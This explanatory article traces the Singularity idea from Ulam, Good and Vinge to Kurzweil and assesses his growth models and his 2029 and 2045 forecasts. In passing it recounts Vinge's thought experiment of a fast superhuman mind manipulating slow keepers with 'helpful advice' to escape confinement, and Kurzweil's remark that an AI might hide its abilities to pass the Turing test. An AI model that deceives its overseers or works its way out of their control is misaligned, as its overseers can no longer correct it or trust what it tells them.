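# The Singularity hypothesis: AI surpassing human intelligence in the 2030s, and whether anyone can foresee what follows

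## What "the Singularity" means and where the idea came from

The Singularity is a possible future period of technological change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life. In the most common version today, artificial intelligence becomes smarter than people and then improves itself at an accelerating rate, causing changes too fast for people to understand. Writers disagree about what would cause such a period and how much of it anyone could foresee. The idea's best-known advocate, the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil, expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive around 2045. The idea is older than Kurzweil's books, and the first person to record it was not writing about AI.

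### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

John von Neumann, a mathematician who also did early work on the theory of computing, died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. This acceleration, he wrote, appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam recorded only this one sentence about the idea. Later authors often print it as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation. It refers to technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

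In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no ordinary value. For example, as x shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, y = 1/x climbs from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and at x = 0 it has no value. Physicists use the same word for the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite in theory and the known laws of physics break down. A black hole's event horizon is the boundary from inside which no light escapes. Writers on the Singularity also borrow that term for a date after which prediction becomes difficult or impossible.

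In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, and guessed that it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

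Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its present name. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He set out the idea more fully at a NASA-sponsored symposium in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event a singularity because, once it comes, "our models must be discarded" and a different reality takes over.

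Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Only the first is AI in the usual sense. He distinguished his idea from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. Though his opening lines sound more certain, he allowed that the Singularity might never happen, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a window with four years left.

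Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from trends in computing. *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) described a future in which machines greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) was about human and machine intelligence growing closer together. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) adopted Vinge's term and made it famous. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, defines the Singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly, and explains it by a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology speeds up its own development. The chapter also quotes Good's passage about the last invention but omits his condition that the machine be docile.

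Kurzweil changed his definition slightly in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He describes people merging with AI and multiplying the computing power of their brains by millions, and he calls this event the Singularity. He therefore uses the word for both a period of rapid change and a specific change to human minds. Vinge's Singularity could happen without such a merger.

### Three claims under one name

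Authors have used the word "Singularity" in many senses. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature. Most of them fall into three groups, which Sandberg says the philosopher Nick Bostrom first noted in 1998. In the best-known version of this division, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools of thought, called Accelerating Change, the Intelligence Explosion and the Event Horizon. He gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

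**Accelerating change** is the claim that technological progress keeps speeding up because each advance helps produce the next. People expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as they have already lived through, so if the claim is true, they expect too little. The strong version adds that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict roughly when a given invention, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as an advocate.

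Someone can believe this without believing the rest. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who takes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe 2099. If AI set off an intelligence explosion, progress would be faster than that trend. And if nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds, the forecaster has no basis for describing 2099.

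**An intelligence explosion** is a rapid rise in machine intelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a more capable successor that is better at AI research. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits.

A person could accept all this and still think that technology has advanced at a steady, unremarkable pace for the past century. Good's argument is about what happens once a machine can design machines, and it doesn't depend on how fast technology advanced before then. They could also reject strict limits on foresight. LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, gives a reason in its entry on the event horizon thesis: if we can predict what a superintelligence will want, we can predict that it will probably get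 it, even without knowing how.

**Limits on foresight** is the claim that people can foresee little or nothing of what will happen after minds greater than their own arrive. In the core version of this claim, the future becomes far stranger than most science fiction. The strong version is that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superior mind would do requires a mind at least as good. Yudkowsky credits this school of thought to Vinge.

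In a remark to the writer Kevin Kelly, which Elon University reproduces, Vinge called his own claim "very narrow". He said that if people ever make a machine as smart as a human, it is a small leap to one that is smarter, and things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". This claim does not depend on a growth curve. Someone could hold it while expecting the machine to arrive after centuries of slow work and never improve itself. Vinge himself used the trend in computer hardware to date the Singularity, and he expected runaway improvement. But in a talk to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) also advised, "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated".

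Yudkowsky separated the schools to show that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. The separation also helps show which claim a piece of evidence supports. A chart of falling computer prices bears directly on accelerating change, but it leaves open whether an AI system can design a better AI system, and it is very little help in judging whether anyone could foresee the result.

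Public figures still conflate the claims. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", but described it as part of one long exponential with no single tipping point. That is much closer to accelerating change than to Vinge's point at which all models fail.

### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI is AI that can do the intellectual work people can do. This definition leaves open how many kinds of work count and whether the machine must match an average person or an expert, so authors pick a test. In 2005, Kurzweil used the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. A system might pass one such test years before another, so two forecasts of "human-level AI" can be about different things.

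Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond that of the most capable people. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early and demanding definition, since the machine must outperform people at every intellectual activity. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

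In the 2005 talk, Vinge called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a "hard takeoff" if it took hours or days and a "soft takeoff" if it took years. He thought a soft takeoff might leave people time to plan.

### Kinds of growth

These writers all discuss growth, but they don't all mean the same kind. Linear growth adds a fixed amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by a fixed factor and is easy to overlook early on. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake where the lily pads keep doubling. The owner sees no danger while they cover less than one percent of the water, but seven more doublings multiply them by 128 and fill the lake.

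In double exponential growth, the growth rate rises exponentially. Kurzweil thinks information technology grows this way because cheaper computers attract more money for research, which makes the next improvements come faster. A quantity growing like this soon becomes enormous, but it is still finite at any date.

A finite-time singularity, by contrast, is growth that reaches infinity at a definite date in a mathematical model. Scott Alexander gives a simple example in the essay *1960*. Suppose a population takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take only 2,000 years in total, so the population in the model has no finite value at the end of that period.

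The table shows how a quantity starting at 1 increases under each kind of growth. In the double exponential column, the quantity doubles once in the first period, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on. The last column gives the value of 5/(5 − t), where t is the number of periods that have passed.

| Periods passed | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (double) | Double exponential | Finite-time singularity |
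|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 | no finite value |

The column that ends in infinity lags behind the other three for most of the way. It only catches up with linear growth after four periods, then passes 50 at t = 4.9 and 500 at t = 4.99. So a curve can be steep without having a singularity, and one that does have a singularity may rise slowly until shortly before reaching it.

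Sandberg gives an equation that covers three of the four columns. Let X be the stock of knowledge, and let it grow at the rate

X′ = g·X^φ

where g is a constant and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ = 0, existing knowledge gives no help and growth is linear. If φ = 1, growth is exponential. With any φ above 1, even slightly, X reaches infinity in finite time. The last column of the table is the case φ = 2 with g = 1/5. Double exponential growth falls between exponential growth and the finite-time kind, and no value of φ produces it.

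Almost nobody expects the Singularity to involve a literal infinity. Sandberg includes "infinite progress" in the list of nine meanings but notes that "Few, if any, hold this to be plausible". Kurzweil calls the word a metaphor and writes that rates of change will stay finite, though they may look like a rupture to people who have not extended their minds with machines. Vinge likewise explained in a 2005 talk that the term refers to a place where the rules profoundly change, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. Sandberg complains that the name has nevertheless led some readers to dismiss the subject as unphysical.

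An infinity in a model can still be informative, since it marks a date by which something the model leaves out must take over. In the most famous example, *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in 1960 by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of human population. It predicted that if growth went on as before, the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, which was last month. Alexander says the exact day was mostly a joke, and that people cannot do much more than double their numbers in a generation, whatever the formula allows. The curve fitted the data available in 1960 well, but *End of the world in 2026?* shows that actual population growth diverged from it around 2000, and attributes the failure to finite resources, which the equation had left out.

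## Kurzweil's case: accelerating returns, with dates of 2029 and 2045

The population equation of 1960 left out finite resources, and critics often object that forecasts of ever faster technology do too. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns includes an answer to this objection. He uses the law to forecast the price of computing, and he bases his dates for human-level AI and the Singularity largely on that forecast. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the argument and a mathematical model.

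### The law step by step

Technology improves through feedback, because each stage supplies the tools for the next. The first computer designers drew their circuits on paper and assembled the machines by hand, while today's designers use computers that work out many details of the next generation. Better tools therefore bring the next tools sooner. Improvements also multiply, so if a new circuit doubles a machine's speed and a better processor design triples it, the machine runs six times as fast. Kurzweil concludes that the speed and cost-effectiveness of a technology grow exponentially.

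The money that cheaper computing attracts adds more feedback, and turns exponential growth into double exponential growth.

Kurzweil (2020), in *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm and describes its life as an S-curve of slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as the method nears its limit. During the last phase, research money flows into a replacement, which usually already works in some niche. For example, engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller and still keep the vacuum. By around 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios, and they replaced tubes in computers too, which started a new S-curve. The long exponential trend is a chain of such curves.

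Critics of exponential forecasts cite the rabbits of Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process draws on two almost unlimited resources: the designs and tools that earlier stages have produced, and the variety of its surroundings. That variety comes from mutations and changing environments in biology, and from human ingenuity and changing markets in technology. He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computing, but he projects from his models that computing won't reach that limit this century.

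Kurzweil applies the law to the whole history of life. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the body plans of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* a few hundred thousand. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and by AD 1000 a major change of method took a century or two. He estimates that the rate of progress now doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That total is correct if progress throughout each decade runs at the rate reached by the decade's end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800.

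Kurzweil's argument depends most on new paradigms replacing old ones. Feedback explains why a technology with room to improve will improve faster, but it doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready when that technology reaches its limits. To argue that one will be, Kurzweil relies on history, especially that of computing.

### Five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He found five paradigms:

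- electromechanical calculators, such as those that processed the 1890 US census
- relay machines, which wartime codebreakers used
- vacuum tubes, as in the computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for the broadcaster CBS
- separate transistors, as in the machines behind the first space launches
- integrated circuits, the only paradigm to which Moore's law applies

Computing power per dollar kept rising through all four changes of method. Kurzweil was more struck that the line curved upwards on a logarithmic chart, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by 2001.

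Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. He thought a sixth computing paradigm would follow, with circuits built in three dimensions like the brain, and he favoured carbon nanotubes for it. He calculated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

### The equations

Kurzweil's model has two main quantities. V is the power of computers per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

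V = C1·W

W = C2·∫V dt

The second equation means that W grows at the rate C2·V. Substituting the first gives

W′ = C1·C2·W

Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which is the case φ = 1 in Sandberg's equation. Writing k for C1·C2, the solution is W = W₀·e^(kt), where W₀ is the knowledge that exists at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth, and V grows in the same way. Kurzweil's integral begins at zero, which taken strictly would leave knowledge at zero forever, so W₀ must be greater than zero.

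He then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. Let N = e^(nt). The growth of knowledge now depends on the power of each computer and on how much computing people buy:

W′ = k·e^(nt)·W

Dividing by W and integrating gives

W = W₀·exp[(k/n)·(e^(nt) − 1)]

The growth rate of W, k·e^(nt), itself rises exponentially, so W grows as an exponential of an exponential. This is the double exponential growth that Kurzweil wanted to explain.

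The formula he prints is different:

V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this equals Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), and the growth rate rises only linearly. Over equal periods the rate might go 1, 2, 3, 4, whereas in a double exponential it would go 1, 2, 4, 8. Read literally, the printed formula is neither a solution of his own equations nor a double exponential. The mistake does little harm to his argument, because the curve he fits to the data has the correct form.

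Kurzweil's model assumes that a unit of knowledge yields as much computing power later as it did early on. He calls this conservative because innovations usually multiply one another, though economists who study diminishing returns would call it generous. The model also assumes that computers produce new knowledge in proportion to their power, and its equations leave out human researchers. If people still have to supply the ideas, more computing power speeds up research by less than the model implies.

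### The curve he fitted

For real machines, Kurzweil gives this formula for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023, the exponent on 3.4 is (2023 − 1900)/100 = 1.23. Then 3.4^1.23 is about 4.505, six times that is 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03. The formula gives 10^16.03, or about 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second. The table shows this and three other years, with the doubling time that the formula implies.

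| Year | Exponent | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | −5.0 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 2000 | 9.4 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2023 | 16.0 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2049 | 26.2 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 8 months |

In 1900, $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours. Under the formula, the same amount buys close to 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, which is Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the computing power of one human brain. In 2049 it buys close to 2 × 10^26, his figure for ten billion brains. The curve crosses the two thresholds during those years, which are also the dates Kurzweil gives.

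Kurzweil fitted the curve to twentieth-century machines, so everything after 2000 is extrapolation. From 2000 onwards he also switched from counting conventional calculations to counting the simpler ones that a neural network needs, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper. That change brings his dates forward by about six years.

### How much computing a brain needs

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He considered this on the high side. In *So what is the singularity?* (2005), he lowered it to 10^16 and mentioned that some estimates were a hundred times smaller. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he uses 10^14, according to the review *Will our children become cyborgs?*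 (2024).

His estimate has therefore fallen by a factor of 200 since 2001. Kurzweil argued from the beginning that even large errors in this estimate would move his dates by only a few years, and on his curve a factor of 200 moves them by about seven. But the change does affect whether the hardware arrived on time. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil gives the price-performance of the best recent machines as half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10^14 for $1,000. That equals five brains by his 2024 estimate but a twentieth of a brain by his 2005 estimate.

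The unit is also imprecise. The reviewer, who spent much of a career making computer code more efficient, points out that engineers once rated machines by instructions per second and later by arithmetic operations per second. Even counting instructions is inexact, because one might take a single clock cycle and another six.

### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil called fast hardware necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. By that he meant the full range of human abilities, including music, moving through the physical world and responding properly to emotion. For the software, he proposed copying the brain's methods. Researchers would scan brains in ever finer detail, turn the scans into mathematical models of one region after another, and build the same methods into machines.

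This would not require copying every connection. The human genome contains about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and Kurzweil put the initial design of the brain at roughly 100 million bytes. The rest of the brain's complexity comes from its contact with the world. He took this as evidence that engineers could manage the design. He cited an early success by Lloyd Watts, whose software modelled much of the human hearing system and located and identified sounds in real time. Models like this needed about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons could in theory perform, which also suggests that the estimate of 2 × 10^16 was too high.

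By 2005 researchers had models of a couple of dozen brain regions. Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling about every year, and he expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the 2005 book's reasoning, points out that although Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing fast, he doesn't compare its pace with that of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Sharper scans also don't guarantee a better understanding of what they show.

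In his 2024 book, Kurzweil credits neural networks, which learn from examples, for recent AI. Earlier programmers tried to write an expert's rules one by one, but these rules interact. Ten rules can combine in 1,023 ways, each a possible source of error, and eventually a new rule causes more mistakes than it fixes. A neural network avoids this problem because nobody writes the rules. It adjusts the strengths of its connections until its answers improve.

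Kurzweil recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt, who had built one of the first neural networks, told him that its main weakness came from having only one layer. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than were available, and they became practical only in the 2010s. Between 1969 and 2016, the price-performance of computing rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion.

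This history partly supports Kurzweil's case. If training turns cheap computing into ability, the price of computing is a better guide to AI progress than it seemed in 2001, when progress also appeared to depend on advances in brain science. However, the history also weakens his case, because the networks only roughly resemble brains and their success owes little to the brain scanning on which he based his date. His 2001 essay did also describe the other route, training large neural networks and having them read all of the world's literature, which he thought possible after computers learned to read on their own in the 2010s.

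### Why a machine would not stop at the human level

Kurzweil expects AI to pass the human level as soon as it gets there. The reason he repeats most often is that a computer that has learned a skill can copy it to billions of others in seconds, while someone who has learned French can't transfer that knowledge to a friend, who has to study for years as well. Computers are also much faster. A connection in the brain performs about 200 calculations per second, and electronic circuits in 2001 were already some ten million times faster. Computers also remember billions of facts accurately.

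AI Impacts objects that having some advantages doesn't make a machine better overall. This would be a good reply if the machine were still behind people in other respects, but a machine that passes Kurzweil's test can't be far behind, since it has to match people where they are strongest. Kurzweil even expects that a program would have to hide its abilities in order to pass the Turing test, because instant answers to hard math problems would give it away.

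Kurzweil's last reason is self-improvement. He wrote in 2005 that AI will have access to its own design and will redesign itself in faster and faster cycles, which is the basic idea of an intelligence explosion. Yet this makes no visible difference to his dates. He fitted his curve to machines designed by people, and he extends it to 2049 without changing it in 2029, when he expects machines to take over the designing. Yudkowsky's criticism of forecasters who extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI applies here.

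### Why 2029 and why 2045

In his first book, Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. Since 1999 he has predicted that this will happen in 2029. In 2005 he reasoned that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain by 2020, that researchers would have models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and that engineers would combine the two by the end of the decade. He uses the Turing test as his measure and has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions of the test.

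For 2045 he compares the computing power that industry makes each year with the power of all human brains together. AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation from the 2005 book:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
3. The world will then spend about $10^12 a year on computing. This buys at least 10^26 calculations per second, so each year's new computers will match the whole human race.
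4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. The same spending will then buy 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

Kurzweil places the Singularity in the mid-2040s rather than the early 2030s because he thinks the expansion of intelligence will not be profound enough until then. AI Impacts reasonably finds this unclear. A civilisation that doubles its total thinking capacity every year would already be very different from today's, and the argument gives no reason to choose a factor of one billion as the threshold. The mid-2040s date works better as an upper limit, by which something drastic should have happened. AI Impacts also notes that the calculation counts the computers made in a year when it should count all those in use, though this changes the result little if computers last only a few years.

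### What changed in 2024

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps both dates. In an interview that year with the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil said AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029 but that he was "sticking with" 2045.

The growth behind the dates looks different, however. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that the price-performance of information technology was doubling about every year. He now gives about sixteen months, which fits his calculation that a dollar buys 11,200 times as much computing as when the 2005 book came out. His 2001 curve implies a doubling time of eleven months by 2023. In the interview he called the trend "an absolutely straight line" on a logarithmic graph. That describes ordinary exponential growth, but in 2001 he had stressed that the line bent upwards. Part of the difference arises because the new chart begins in 1939 and leaves out most of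 the slow early decades. But *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports an average doubling time of 18.4 months over eighty years of the chart, so the pace has picked up only slightly.

For Kurzweil's 2005 calculation to hold, computing per dollar must rise a billionfold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which takes about thirty doublings. At sixteen months per doubling, that would take forty years and end in the 2070s. In fifteen years, computing per dollar would rise only about 2,400 times. Without faster doubling or an enormous rise in spending, computing would not reach the 2005 threshold by 2045.

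The newer definition of the Singularity, in which people extend their own minds millions of times over, is much easier to meet. If $1,000 bought 5 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2023 and that amount doubled every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy about 4.6 × 10^19 in 2045. At 10^14 per brain, that is the equivalent of roughly 460,000 brains, and about $2,000 would buy the equivalent of a million. Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date while lowering both his estimate of the brain's computing power and the amount of computing that defines the Singularity.

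### Merging with machines in the 2030s

Kurzweil expects AI to become part of people's minds, not a separate species that competes with them. He thinks that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. Artificial neurons there would act as further layers and allow more abstract thinking. He expects this artificial part of the mind to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time such connections exist, and to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same.

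The connection depends on nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. In 2001 he expected them by about 2030. Billions would travel through the capillaries of the brain, first to scan it and later to communicate with its neurons. They could also replace the signals from the senses to put a person into a virtual world that seemed real. He thought people who chose to remain purely biological would see the machines as servants, and that meeting all these people's needs would take only a tiny part of the machines' capacity.

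He has kept to this plan. *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (MIT SHASS, 2025) reports on an October 2025 lecture in which he said that molecule-sized robots would enter the brain without surgery in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud, and that human intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045. He also predicted "longevity escape velocity" by roughly 2032, when medical progress would start to give people back at least a year of life expectancy for every year they lived, beginning with those who look after their health most carefully. In an essay he wrote at 53, around 2001, he had expected this within ten years. *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026) reports that scientists find the new date intriguing but are far from convinced.

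TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes Kurzweil as saying on the podcast *Moonshots* that AI in 2026 would remind people of human-level intelligence without convincing them, and that this might change in 2027 or 2028. In September 2026 he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and a millionfold gain in human intelligence by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. Two months later, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) printed his latest defence of merging humans with AI. He said that AI "did not come from Mars" but was made by people, and he sees it as another way for them to expand their own thinking. Fortune also lists him as an adviser to Subsense, which develops brain–computer interfaces.

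The merger is the least supported part of his forecast. The trend in computing prices shows how much artificial capacity people could afford, but not how much of it a brain could use. The reader who reviewed the 2024 book doubts that a connected brain could handle enough data to even double its capacity, and asks when the brain would stop mattering in such a system. By Kurzweil's figures, the brain would supply about one millionth of the total capacity by 2045.

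It is also uncertain whether the same person would still exist afterwards. Kurzweil himself pointed out that if someone copied his brain into a machine while he slept, he would wake up as before, so the copy could not be him. Replacing his neurons a few at a time seems harmless, since he would feel like the same man after each step. But the result would be the same as copying his brain and destroying the original. He did not claim to have solved the puzzle, and observed that ordinary bodies replace their particles all the time. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Fortune quotes alongside him, thinks people who enhance their brains too far may end their own lives without knowing it.

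## What Vinge and Kurzweil say can and cannot be foreseen

Kurzweil's plan to merge people with machines also affects how much he thinks they can foresee. If people's minds grow along with their technology, those who live through the Singularity may understand events that would baffle anyone today. Vinge was mostly concerned with people whose minds stay as they are, and he was much less hopeful that they could see ahead. Popular accounts often say that Kurzweil considers everything after the Singularity unforeseeable, which is closer to Vinge's view than to his own.

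### Vinge's opaque wall

Vinge explained the Singularity by comparing how fast animals, people and superhuman minds can solve problems. Animals adapt mainly through natural selection, which tests each change in the real world and can take many generations. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Superhuman minds would imagine results much faster still. Vinge thought this would make the world as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

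Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effect. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out in detail what technology could do. They had once been able to set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead, but more and more of them now felt "an opaque wall across the future", only a short way off. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a time after human beings, and by 1993 even interplanetary ones did. A writer who extrapolated carefully would expect superhuman minds to arrive before the empire, and could not say what those minds would do.

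Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a day or a month after the Singularity. His main analogy was the rise of humankind, with people now in the position of the animals. He objected that Good's ultraintelligent machine would not be a tool for people, any more than people are tools for rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online discussion on SCIFI.COM, Vinge warned that comparing a meeting between superhumans and people to one between a technological civilisation and an earlier human one was too mild. He said there were better analogies in the animal kingdom, or in creatures still more primitive. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he wrote that events after the Singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", which makes long-term thinking impractical almost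 by definition. He devoted that talk to the possibility that the Singularity never comes.

### Faster minds and better minds

The flatworm comparison fits only one of the two kinds of superhuman mind that Vinge described. The other, weak superhumanity, is a human-like mind running at high speed. Vinge introduced it while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. He imagined a prisoner confined to a house, whose only contact is with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters.

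Readers can follow this example because the prisoner is an ordinary person with a great deal of time. They can imagine being the prisoner and guess at a plan, even if they could never carry it out as quickly. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which would be tens of thousands of years for a mind running a million times faster.

Vinge found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity, a mind of a better kind, would be like, though its difference from the weak kind seemed profound to him. He observed that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind. He believed that thinking about the strong kind would produce the best guesses about the world after the Singularity, so he did not regard all guessing as useless.

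### What Vinge predicted all the same

Many of Vinge's predictions are about the approach to the Singularity, before the point beyond which he thought events couldn't be foreseen. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, until productive jobs belonged to a small and shrinking elite and the old forecasts of technological unemployment came true. He also expected radical ideas to spread faster, and thought the time they took to become commonplace had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months. He predicted that critics of machine intelligence would get favorable press coverage until hardware matched the brain. He thought self-aware machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, because developing the software would involve many false starts.

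He also described what people would see if he was wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the computers of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s. People would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up".

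Vinge thought the Singularity, if it came, would probably unfold faster than any earlier technical revolution. He thought it might surprise even the researchers who caused it, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters. In the 2002 discussion, he considered it possible that a second and third generation of machines would follow within weeks.

Vinge even made some claims about what would follow the Singularity. Strongly superhuman minds would communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. Vinge called these essential features of the Singularity. He concluded that the new era would not fit ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging minds with only slow connections between them, although he thought some notions of ethics would still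 apply.

Vinge makes a similar argument about immortality. A mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, he wrote, because within a few thousand years it would be repeating itself like a loop of tape. To go on living, it would have to grow, and eventually it would have little fellow feeling for the mind it once was. He draws this general conclusion from general facts about minds, without needing to know what any particular mind would want.

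Vinge did not predict whether the outcome would be good. He thought humans might go extinct, or might become their own successors and live as long as the universe allowed. He compared the start of the process to an avalanche, which a small push can set off, and admitted that it might not be clear which push was the right one. In 2002 he said he was not convinced that any particular scenario was the most likely.

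### Kurzweil's first answers, 1990 to 2002

Kurzweil's first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), ended with the prospect of machine intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence. In the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he recalled that this had seemed a poignant conclusion and that he "found it difficult to look beyond so transforming an outcome". In his 1999 book, he tried to describe human life past that point.

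By 2001, Kurzweil was confident that he could say something about what follows the Singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that human brains are severely limited but capable of enough abstraction to make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". He acknowledged that "some would say" people cannot comprehend the Singularity and therefore cannot look past its event horizon, but after twenty years of thought, he felt that people could understand many sides of it. The same essay contains a much more alarming passage, in which progress becomes too fast for people to follow and gets out of their control, but there Kurzweil was describing how it would look to people with today's minds.

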